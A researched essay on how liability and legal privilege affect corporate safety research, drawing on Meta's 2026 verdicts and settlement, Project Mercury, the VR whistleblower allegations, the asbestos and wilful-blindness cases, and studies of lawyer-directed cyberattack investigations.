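Two juries found against Meta in the same week of March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for breaking state consumer protection law. It found that Meta had failed to protect minors from online predators and had misled the public about safety, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta's back-to-back courtroom losses* that the jury awarded a 20-year-old woman $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

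Internal research helped start the litigation and supply its evidence. A group of state attorneys general began investigating Meta after newspapers reported in 2021 on what the company knew about Instagram's effects on teenagers (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC says the states' federal claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, obtained through discovery. After the March verdicts, Lexi Hazam, a lawyer for plaintiffs in similar cases, said "we've now seen how powerful that evidence is" (Bloomberg, *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*, 2026).

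The juries did not necessarily punish Meta for doing research. In *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused Meta of having "designed a dangerous product for young users", known it was dangerous and lied about it. Negligently designing a dangerous product is unlawful, and so is deceiving the public about it. Knowing about the danger is not itself unlawful, but it makes negligence and deception easier to prove and can increase the penalty.

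In Los Angeles, the compensation required only negligence, which includes ignoring a danger the companies should have known about. The punitive damages, half of the total, depended much more on what the companies actually knew. In New Mexico, Meta could have kept its research and still avoided the finding that it misled people if it had told them what it had learned. But it would have lost users, and the disclosure would not have excused a failure to protect children.

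Frances Haugen, who leaked the 2021 documents, makes a similar distinction. She told NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* that Meta had weighed the pros and cons of different designs and repeatedly chosen the more profitable option over the safer one. Her complaint is about those choices, but the research reveals them, so a company lawyer may not find the distinction very reassuring.

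The later cases have cost Meta far more. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that in August 2026 the judge in New Mexico ordered the company to pay another $567 million and take measures to protect young users. The federal trial in Oakland opened on August 18, after an appeals court refused to stop it. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the states told jurors Meta had hidden what it knew, and that Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry.

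The trial ended eight days later without a verdict. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, and the judge approved the deal the same day. The total could fall to $12.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Because the settlement covers the COPPA claims, no jury decided whether Meta had actual knowledge of the children whose data it collected. The settlement requires Meta to run "robust" checks on users' ages, which COPPA alone would not have made it do. An independent auditor will also have access to the company's internal documents and data, as Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* explains.

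Suits by individuals and school districts continue. Meta said it would appeal both March verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told the Harvard Gazette that the companies were almost certain to invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If that argument succeeds, the Los Angeles award will be overturned, however damaging the internal research was.

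The largest penalty so far comes from a separate case about what Meta told Facebook users in New Mexico about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. In September 2026, a jury counted 43,899,720 wilful violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000. The maximum was about $219 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Such penalties grow with the number of violations, so a firm that did very little research could still owe an enormous sum if it misled enough people.

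### Ignorance as a defence

A firm that decides not to study a harm also takes a legal risk, because courts can hold it to constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known, whether or not it did. The leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1973. Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation in Texas for more than 30 years and developed asbestosis and a fatal cancer. The evidence suggested that the manufacturers had never tested how their products affected insulation workers.

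The court counted this against them. It held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, keep up with scientific discoveries and test the product itself. The amount of research required depends on how dangerous the product might be. A manufacturer also can't wait for somebody else to point out a danger. Under this rule, skipping a study can itself be evidence of negligence.

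Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha had copied a French firm's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't mention that it had copied the design. The lawyer missed the French firm's US patent, and Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known the patent existed.

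The Supreme Court rejected that defence because Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This was a patent case, but the Court borrowed the idea from criminal law, and lower courts have used the test in other areas. The test seems to fit a firm that designs a safety study to miss a harm it already suspects.

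Not studying a harm also has practical disadvantages. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so a firm that advertises an untested product as safe can face FTC action even if nobody has shown that the product is dangerous. A firm without studies also has less evidence to defend itself with. If its product is dangerous, it will keep selling it for longer, injuring more people and facing more lawsuits.

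These are good reasons for a firm to study a harm that outsiders are likely to discover anyway, but they are weaker when only the firm has the necessary data. Borel's lawyers could rely on decades of published medical research about asbestos. Someone suing over an untested recommendation algorithm may have nothing comparable. They would have to show what the missing study would have found and how a warning or a safer design would have prevented the injury. Many US courts make this harder by refusing to treat a failure to test as a separate wrong. The plaintiff has to prove a defective design or an inadequate warning, and the missing test is only part of the argument.

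Wilful blindness is also hard to prove against a firm that stops looking early. The *Global-Tech* test requires a strong suspicion, which a firm that never runs a first survey may never form. If it did, the evidence is probably in emails or complaints, so the doctrine works best against firms that had already learned a lot. The Court held that negligence is not enough, so the test does not cover a firm that merely should have suspected a danger.

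A firm held liable on constructive knowledge usually pays less than one that actually knew of the harm. The jury in *Borel* found no gross negligence, which Texas required for punitive damages, and set the damages at about $79,000. Someone deciding whether to commission a study might reasonably conclude that ignorance would make a lawsuit harder for plaintiffs to win and punitive damages less likely. That advantage is greatest for new harms that outsiders can't measure, but the firm's own research on those harms would also be the most useful to everyone else.

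## What did Meta do after its research leaked in 2021?

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began reporting on documents that Frances Haugen had taken from Meta. Lawsuits later made public the messages Meta's executives sent each other about the leak, so the record of the company's reaction is unusually full. But the reaction is hard to interpret, partly because Meta had dropped an important study of its own about a year before the Journal's first story.

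### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, planned an experiment code-named Project Mercury. It would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. The survey firm Nielsen would help run it, and the researchers would combine survey answers with the apps' logs and data on phone use. School districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube obtained the plans through discovery and described them in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

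Most research on social media can't separate cause from effect. If heavy users are more anxious, the app may be making them anxious, or anxious people may be using it more. Random assignment largely solves this, because the people assigned to stop using the app should otherwise resemble the people who aren't. Meta's researchers thought their design was of "much higher quality" than the outside literature, and called the work one of the company's first causal studies of how Facebook affects people's lives.

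In a pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project. The plan covered Facebook and Instagram, but the pilot result that the districts quote concerns only Facebook. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the research as covering both apps. A later version of the same Reuters story, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentions only Facebook.

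Meta said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased the participants. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Horwitz that the company stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had cherry-picked their quotations. The method does have a weakness, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and someone who has read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and then say so. But any study that asks people to quit an app has this problem, so it was foreseeable in 2019, and a pilot is a good time to look for a way round it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, doubted that media coverage could explain the whole effect. An employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

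The districts' account doesn't include the number of people in the pilot or the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much the pilot proved, but it was at least a reason to run the full study.

One employee worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. The fear of a leak was a reason to publish, but Meta didn't. In December 2020 it told the Senate that it could not determine whether heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The districts call that answer a lie. It may have been literally defensible, since the districts don't say that the pilot looked at teenage girls, but it left out the most relevant experiment Meta had.

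### The emails of September 2021

On 14 September 2021, the Journal reported a finding that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Clegg, Sheryl Sandberg and other executives that recent events had made him wonder whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. The email was marked privileged and confidential in its subject line, but New Mexico's attorney general obtained it through discovery, and it became public in 2026, just before the state's trial. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of The Verge's report, quotes the exchange at length.

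Zuckerberg complained that firms that studied harms less got less criticism. Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", he wrote, and this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube seemed to be ignoring problems on purpose, and that Twitter and Snap perhaps couldn't afford the research. He also wrote that Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, which made it look as though its platforms had more of it.

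In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers suspect a silent firm of hiding something and buy less from it. Zuckerberg thought Apple's silence was not hurting it. If he was right, a firm whose research might leak had little reason to look for bad results.

Apple was a poor comparison for Meta because, as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out, Apple doesn't run a social network, and iMessage is an encrypted messaging service. YouTube and Snap have also published some work on young people's safety, although Snap's annual index of digital well-being only began in 2022.

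In Hughes and Swift's summary, Zuckerberg asked whether to stop the research altogether. The passages quoted by The Verge are milder, and in one of them he says the company deserves praise for studying these problems.

At least two executives wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president in charge of central products, expected more leaks but thought that trying to understand the issues was "the responsible thing to do". He suggested limiting the work to problems that already showed some clear correlation with use of Meta's products. However, a firm often needs a study to discover such a correlation. David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed and added that Meta needed the research to make a good product, whatever it did for society.

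A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's work on platform integrity, set out several options. The mildest was to bring the teams that studied sensitive topics together, so that Meta could control who saw their work. The most drastic was to disband them and pay outsiders for such research when the company needed it. The executives chose to bring the teams together. They planned to announce this after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress that December, but Mosseri objected that the news would leak and he would look as if he had been hiding something. Meta announced the change before the hearing.

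These emails are the best evidence that the leak itself changed how Meta handled research, because the executives were discussing the leak and gave it as their reason. They are also evidence against the simplest version of the chilling effect, since the executives considered getting rid of the teams and decided not to. Centralising research does not necessarily reduce the amount of it, but it does mean that fewer of the people who design the product learn what the researchers found, and that a small group can turn a study down.

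### Rules for sensitive topics

After the leak, Meta gave its researchers new rules, which ten senators described in a letter to Zuckerberg based on documents and declarations from whistleblowers (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). Meta explained in an internal Q&A that it had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of doing and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations. Under a "Social Issues Protocol", research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and trafficking needed extra review in advance. Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, the subject of the leak's most damaging finding.

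Meta told the Washington Post that the changes were meant to make research accurate and get its findings into product decisions. Cayce Savage, who was the lead researcher on young users of Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets, gave the Senate a different account in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. Research managers and a company lawyer told Savage that the rules were meant to protect researchers if their work leaked, and the lawyer added that the rules would "mitigate risk" to Meta.

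Both explanations may be partly true. A second reviewer can catch a badly worded survey or a claim that the data don't support, but forbidding researchers from asking a question doesn't make their work more accurate.

According to the senators, Meta's lawyers cited the leak when they turned studies down, but also "regulatory concerns" and the company's wish to avoid actual knowledge of children on its platforms. Such knowledge triggers COPPA's requirements, so Meta would have had a reason to avoid counting children even without the leak.

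### What the virtual reality researchers alleged

In September 2025, six current and former employees, represented by the legal group Whistleblower Aid (2025), told Congress and two federal agencies that Meta had suppressed or altered research on harm to children, much of it in virtual reality (VR). Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, who had led safety research on Meta's VR headsets, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September.

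*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) gives the most specific account of strategic ignorance. Sattizahn's first studies after moving to Meta's VR division in early 2022 found that 44% of users had experienced harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39% reported, so it sounds worse than it is, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says that Meta then removed questions about psychological and emotional harm from later research because it considered the answers too "risky" to have, and that it wanted reports to describe the harms as an industry-wide problem, without singling out Meta.

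If this is right, anyone with both versions of the survey could check it. The change would also mean that Meta measured emotional harm once, found it, and then could no longer tell whether its later safety features reduced it.

Sattizahn also says that Meta asked outside contractors to hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. In the other main disputes, Savage answered Meta's denials one by one:

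| Allegation | Meta's reply | Savage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers approved and rejected studies and edited the results | Lawyers only advise and never edit results, and research leaders choose the studies | Lawyers rejected topics, changed survey questions, took findings out of reports and decided who could read them |
| Meta obstructed research on children under 13 | It had no blanket ban, and it consulted children and parents when it created accounts for under-13s | Meta's lawyers took months to suggest a way to study this age group and never gave permission |
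| Meta had researchers in Germany delete evidence about a child | It neither confirmed nor disputed this, but said privacy law requires deletion of children's data collected without a parent's consent | Researchers were interviewing the child's mother, who had consented |
| Meta cancelled Project Horton, an approved study of how to check VR users' ages | It was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates | The parental tools were already public when Meta approved the study, and children give false birth dates |

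In the German case, a teenager and his mother were talking about a younger brother's use of a headset. Savage argues that American and European privacy law didn't apply, because nobody had interviewed the brother or recorded identifying details such as an address. Savage may be reading European law too narrowly, since it also protects information about people who can be identified indirectly, for instance through a relative. Even so, Meta could probably have removed the details that pointed to the family and kept the finding.

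The dispute over lawyers may partly be about the difference between advising and deciding. When a lawyer says a study is too risky and a research manager cancels it, the lawyer has formally given advice and the manager has made the decision. Savage says that managers repeatedly told the team to defer to the lawyers, which would make that distinction meaningless in practice. In documents from the District of Columbia case, researchers recorded lawyers' advice to block or limit work on teenagers. These records also suggest that the distinction meant little, though courts have disagreed about what they show.

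In response to the allegations, Stone said Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Savage replied that Project Horton had also been approved, that some approved studies never happen, and that the complaint was about children in particular. Savage accepts that Sattizahn and others did a good deal of safety research. When lawyers blocked original research on children, Savage read public reviews in the headset's app store instead and found reports of children being harmed.

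The researchers' accounts agree with each other and come with documents, so they are strong evidence that Meta blocked or altered some studies. But the share it blocked is hard to estimate from these accounts, because people who object to a company's conduct are the most likely to become whistleblowers, and researchers whose studies went ahead without trouble had no reason to write to Congress.

### The research that continued

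Some of the best evidence that Meta kept studying harm comes from the school districts, which cite the research to show what the company knew. In 2022 Meta surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 psychiatrists, therapists and other clinicians. Of those in the US, 85% thought social media could be addictive. In the whole group, 81% said it made patients' anxiety disorders worse, and 78% said the same of depressive disorders. Clinicians only see people who need treatment, so their opinions can't replace an experiment like Mercury, but the survey does show that Meta was still asking about sensitive subjects.

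In 2023 Meta began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. Early results showed 37% had low "attentiveness" on Instagram, meaning they used it out of habit or without intending to, and 28% had trouble controlling their use. A second study that year surveyed 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries. Nearly 40% of the teenagers reported low attentiveness. Users who reported it were 20–25% more likely to say the apps interfered with the rest of their lives, assuming the districts' summary describes a relative increase.

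These studies are not small, and Meta's surveys before the leak ranged from a few thousand people to nearly 250,000, so they give no sign that Meta had cut its samples to a token size. Unlike Mercury, none of the three randomly assigned anyone to stop using an app. The two surveys of users concentrated on habit and self-control, while Mercury had measured depression and anxiety. Perhaps lawyers preferred the milder terms, or perhaps the researchers thought that a designer could improve attentiveness.

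Meta employees had the leak in mind. The school-year study began only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute about it. One employee disliked the study's acronym, MYST, because it would make the study "sound more interesting when/if it leaks". According to the districts' brief, Meta has never published the results of either study from 2023.

Meta seems to have rejected other research proposals. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports on documents in which the company turned down employees who wanted to study how social media affected teenagers' health.

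Meta did release one large body of work after the leak, from a project with outside academics on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. The first papers appeared in July 2023. Under the terms described in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company could not restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, who observed the project independently, found the work rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission" in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta had agreed to the terms before the leak, so honoring them doesn't show that it would agree to them again.

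A high-ranking Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because the 2021 leak had shown how people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

### How Meta used what it learned

Meta says it uses its research to improve its products, citing its parental tools and its Teen Accounts, which have built-in protections. The history of parental supervision on Instagram gives this some support. When Meta introduced supervision in 2022, teenagers could turn it off. From November 2023 to March 2025, only 0.38% of young users were enrolled. Teen Accounts later stopped teenagers from turning supervision off. This roughly fits Meta's claim that it uses research to improve its products, but by then Meta also faced lawsuits and pressure from legislators, which may also have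 prompted the change.

The optional reminder to take a break is a less encouraging example. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reported a former Meta data scientist's testimony at the Oakland trial that someone had proposed switching the reminder on by default and the company had refused because of its core metrics. In this case Meta had the data and the fix, so better protection for its research would not have helped the teenagers.

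Chapman and Steinberg's comparison showed that Meta's published European risk assessments left out its figures on whether safety tools worked. Meta's internal records also contained much more serious findings than low take-up of these tools. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design in Harm* reports that in 2023 Meta found an Instagram feature for suggesting accounts had recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors in three months, and that 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request.

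The gap shows that a firm required to publish an assessment can still keep the useful numbers private. It doesn't prove that Meta hid these findings from the European Commission. The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove confidential material from the versions they publish, so officials may have seen more than the public did.

The prospect of exposure also did not stop Meta from collecting such numbers. Many of them come from logs that a platform needs anyway to see whether a feature works. A manager cannot run a product properly without knowing how many people use it, but may notice no difference at work the day after cancelling a study of depression. Exposure probably threatens research on harms much more than it threatens usage data.

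### Rival platforms

Snap looks like the kind of firm Zuckerberg meant. Its head of user research testified that nobody had ever asked her team to study mental health, though she had conducted or overseen thousands of projects. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, admitted under oath that he had never commissioned research on whether Snapchat endangered young people. The company had also never employed an in-house child psychologist or other mental health professional to advise it on the subject.

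Snap did have some knowledge of the problem. Its founders had discussed "Snapchat addiction" as early as 2013. Employees described Streaks, which counts the consecutive days two friends have exchanged messages, as accidentally addictive, and in 2018 Spiegel asked for a plan to remove the feature. Teenagers also wrote to the company in distress when they lost a streak. The school districts therefore accuse Snap of wilful blindness and use the missing studies as part of their case.

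The plaintiffs still seem to have had less evidence against companies that knew less. Horwitz noted that the allegations against the other platforms were mostly less detailed than those against Meta. The districts' lawyers devoted about 12 pages of their brief to what Meta knew about harm, 7 to what TikTok knew, 6 to Snap and 3 to YouTube. Much of the Snap section is about research the company didn't do. Page counts are a crude measure, and Meta may have had more harm to find, but the counts fit Zuckerberg's complaint that the company with the most research gives its critics the most material.

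The evidence on TikTok and YouTube is thinner. TikTok's internal teams expected its time-management tools to do little about harmful use by minors, but neither its European risk assessment nor the audit of it considered whether the tools worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that YouTube's assessment discussed behavioural addiction in children and listed screen-time limits, but didn't explain whether they reduced the risk. Both companies left out this information even though neither had had a leak on the scale of Meta's.

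### How much of this did the leak cause?

Mercury is the main reason for caution. Meta halted it in 2020, when the company's research was still mostly private, so a bad result was enough to end a study without a major leak. Someone who knew only the later history might easily have attributed the decision to Haugen's leak. Employees were already worried about leaks in 2020, so the threat of exposure could have played some part, but the only remark about leaks that the districts quote from the project was in favour of openness.

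Snap did no research on teenagers' mental health before or after Meta's leak, so the leak can't be the reason. Its managers may have feared lawsuits, or they may not have been interested.

A fall in the number of Instagram studies after the leak would have several possible explanations. State attorneys general began investigating Meta in 2021, and the lawsuits followed in 2022. According to Savage, Meta was also moving money and staff from Instagram to virtual reality by January 2022. In late 2022 and early 2023, it announced more than 20,000 job cuts, which would have ended some research whatever its subject.

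The evidence that the leak directly changed who controlled Meta's research is much stronger than the evidence that it changed how much research Meta did. Executives centralised the research teams because of the leak, and staff heard that the new review rules were there in case of another one. The leak was not the only possible reason for barring certain topics, since lawyers also had to consider COPPA and other regulators. Nobody outside Meta can say whether the total amount of research fell, because every collection of documents comes from someone arguing for one side. The plaintiffs picked papers that show knowledge or concealment, the whistleblowers brought the studies they had fought over, and Meta gave a count of approvals without a list.

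The senators asked Meta to provide, by 15 October 2025, every application involving minors under the Social Issues Protocol, with the reasons for any rejection and the name of whoever made the decision. These records would show how often Meta rejected applications and why. Measuring the effect of the leak would also require the proposals that Meta's researchers made before September 2021, including those their managers turned down.

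## What happens to research carried out under lawyers' privilege?

Mark Zuckerberg's email about Apple's lack of research had "privileged" in its subject line, and New Mexico's attorney general obtained it anyway. A label doesn't make a document privileged. The law professor David Levine explained in the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) that some in-house lawyers announce before a meeting that it is privileged, but a court still decides whether it was. A firm that wants to keep a safety study away from plaintiffs therefore has to organise the whole project around its lawyers, which can change what researchers write down and who can read it.

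### How a firm sets up a privileged study

Suppose an electric scooter company has received three reports of battery fires and wants to know how likely more fires are. Normally the head of engineering would hire a testing laboratory, which would send its report to the battery's designers. Anyone who later sued over a fire could obtain that report through discovery.

A company that wants the report to be privileged has a lawyer hire the laboratory, preferably one from an outside firm. The contract states that the tests will help the lawyer advise the company on its legal position. The laboratory takes its instructions from the lawyer and reports only to the lawyer, who decides which employees may see the findings. The legal basis for this is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court held that the privilege can extend to a consultant who helps a lawyer advise a client.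 If the company expects a lawsuit, it can also claim work-product protection for the laboratory's documents.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) lists the facts that US judges consider when a company claims privilege over a cybersecurity investigation. Judges look at who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what service they provided, and whether they worked with anyone other than outside counsel. They also look at what the report contains and who received it. Nearly all of these factors give the company a reason to keep the investigators away from its own engineers, the people most able to fix the problem.

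### Legal and business purposes

Most safety research has more than one purpose. The scooter company wants to know whether it will lose a lawsuit, but it also wants to prevent fires in its scooters. US courts disagree about when attorney-client privilege covers such work. Federal courts in California and the other states of the Ninth Circuit ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington asked only whether it was "one of the significant purposes", which is much easier for a company to show. The Supreme Court took a case that could have settled the matter, but dismissed it in January 2023 without a decision.

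For work-product protection, many courts ask whether the company produced a document because of expected litigation or would have produced something similar anyway. Routine safety work tends to fail this test, since a company that sells scooters has to know whether the batteries are safe even if nobody sues. The protection is therefore weakest for firms that routinely study the safety of their products.

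Capital One, a US bank, lost a dispute of this kind in 2020. In 2019 an intruder had taken personal data on about 100 million Americans. The bank already had a standing contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate incidents. After discovering the breach, it hired a law firm, which signed a new agreement with Mandiant and the bank. Mandiant would do the same kind of work on the same payment terms, but the lawyers would direct the work and receive the report.

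Capital One's customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits, but ruled that it had not shown the report would have looked much different without them. The bank had first paid Mandiant from a retainer that it classed as a business expense. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. A district judge upheld the disclosure order a month later. Schwarcz and colleagues cite that decision as an example of a court dismissing fears that such rulings would harm cybersecurity.

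Companies can reduce this risk by running two investigations, an ordinary one and one for their lawyers. After hackers stole payment card data from the retailer Target in 2013, one Verizon team investigated for the card companies and another for Target's lawyers. A federal judge largely upheld Target's claim that the second team's work was privileged. But running two investigations costs more, and plaintiffs can still obtain the ordinary one.

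Lawyers can also draw a simpler lesson from the Capital One decision, which is to choose investigators who don't already work for the client, show the report to fewer people, or have no report at all. Schwarcz and colleagues say that several articles for lawyers had encouraged skipping the report, and they set out to learn how many lawyers were actually giving that advice.

### What lawyers ask investigators to do

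Researchers interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers often run the whole response to an attack, even though few of them are technical experts. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. One investigator described working with a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

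Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told cyberattack investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. Leaving out recommendations protects the client, because they can read like a list of things it should have done before the attack, but it also withholds advice the client needs.

Lawyers also restricted direct conversations between investigators and the client, and insisted on investigators who were not very familiar with the client's network. They strictly limited which of the client's employees could see the investigators' conclusions. They frequently refused to give anything in writing to insurers, regulators or the police, because sharing a privileged document can end the privilege. They increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

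*Lessons Lost*, a related paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), describes how these habits spread. US companies often insure against cyberattacks, and a policyholder that discovers an attack calls a hotline, typically run by a law firm. The law firm recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. The same few law firms keep appearing on insurers' lists. Of the 24 insurers whose lists the researchers collected in 2022, 20 listed Mullen Coughlin. Investigators depend on these firms for future work, and one investigator said that forensic companies share spreadsheets showing how each law firm, or even each lawyer, wants an investigation presented.

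Lawyers' methods varied, but most participants discouraged investigators from producing formal reports or putting repairs in writing. When investigators did write a report, some lawyers suggested changes that made the client look less culpable, such as obscuring the root cause or the steps that could have prevented the attack. The US government's standard guide to handling security incidents recommends asking what corrective steps would prevent a similar incident, so these changes obscured information that the guide recommends collecting.

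### How much the interviews can show

Woods and colleagues conducted 69 video interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. The first 29 interviews dealt mainly with insurance. The researchers were puzzled about why lawyers were so central, so two experts in law and policy joined the project, and the remaining 40 interviews concentrated on what lawyers advise.

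For this second group, the researchers used the interviews to list specific steps that lawyers take to protect confidentiality. They then reread each transcript for statements that supported, contradicted or qualified each step, and left a blank if a person's view was unclear. Other team members reviewed the classifications.

The sample covers the industry well, including employees of 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that had more than two relationships with insurers. The researchers also wrote to leading lawyers at large firms to find out whether the same advice was common outside the insurance system. But participants were unpaid volunteers, and some came through personal contacts or other interviewees, so the percentage who described a practice isn't a reliable estimate of how common it is.

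The researchers tested their findings about insurance at an online workshop, where practitioners persuaded them to drop one of twelve claims. Lawyers indicated that they wouldn't attend one, so the researchers asked for comments by email on a written summary of the findings about lawyers' advice. That is a weaker check, although lawyers had little reason to invent practices that make them look bad.

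*Lessons Lost* and *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* share three authors and probably draw on many of the same interviews, so they are best read as one body of evidence.

A more serious limit is that interviews show what people do and what they think it causes, but not how many later attacks succeeded because a report was missing. A good security team may fix a flaw that an investigator explains by phone, without a written report. Some of the investigators also sell security products to clients after an attack, so they have a commercial reason to dislike lawyers who keep them away. To measure the damage, someone would have to compare how often similar companies were hacked again with and without lawyers in charge.

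The evidence that privilege affects the form of an investigation is still strong, because lawyers themselves described the advice they gave. The evidence that it affects the number of investigations is much weaker, because a company whose network has been invaded must find the intruder whatever the legal rules on documents, whereas a company can usually put off studying a slow or uncertain harm.

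### Four documents from Meta

The best record of lawyers' influence on that kind of study is the four documents by Meta researchers over which courts in Washington and California disagreed. Meta claimed privilege for the lawyers' advice that the researchers had passed on, although nobody had set the research up as a privileged project.

Meta had given the documents to the District of Columbia in a consumer protection case. The District pointed out that they seemed to contain legal advice, and Meta asked for them back. The District then asked the court to rule that it could keep them. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia assumed in the October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that the documents were privileged, and considered three reasons Meta might have lost that protection.

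Judge Williams rejected two arguments against Meta's claim of privilege. One was that Meta had described the documents too poorly in its log of withheld material. The other was that Meta had waived the privilege, partly because Nick Clegg had denied in a 2021 interview that the company hid unwelcome research. Williams found that the interview didn't waive the privilege, because Clegg hadn't revealed any legal advice or made the statement to gain an advantage in court.

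The District won on the third reason, the crime-fraud exception. In D.C. the exception also covers misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability in the California lawsuits, which had already begun. Williams added in a footnote that the court had not decided whether Meta actually did so. Meta told Bloomberg Law that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025).

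On 12 January 2026, Peter Kang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the federal cases in California, reached the opposite result. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes the order at length. Kang agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence could lose the privilege. But he concluded that Meta had lost no evidence, because it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice.

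The two judges read the documents quite differently. Three of them concern MYST, the study that followed teenagers through a school year.

| Document | How Williams described it | What Kang found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing material that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it | Researchers discussed changing the MYST proposal but apparently didn't make the change |
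| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits | Lawyers discussed redesigning MYST, but the two disputed messages didn't mention altering evidence |
| 4 | Lawyers advised on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested edits, and the slides did change over time |

Kang let Meta withhold the advice but ordered it to produce the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. The ruling depended on those versions existing, and the plaintiffs could ask again if Meta failed to produce them. In May, Kang rejected another attempt by the states to use the crime-fraud exception, this time over in-house lawyers' advice to alter a slide deck, but again ordered Meta to produce the original, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in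 social media MDL* (2026).

A state court in Los Angeles ruled for Meta on 15 January. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes the court as saying that lawyers' privilege covers advice on the direction of a client's future research, how to describe the research, and whether to publish it. The protection holds as long as nobody destroys evidence about the research or conceals it in the litigation.

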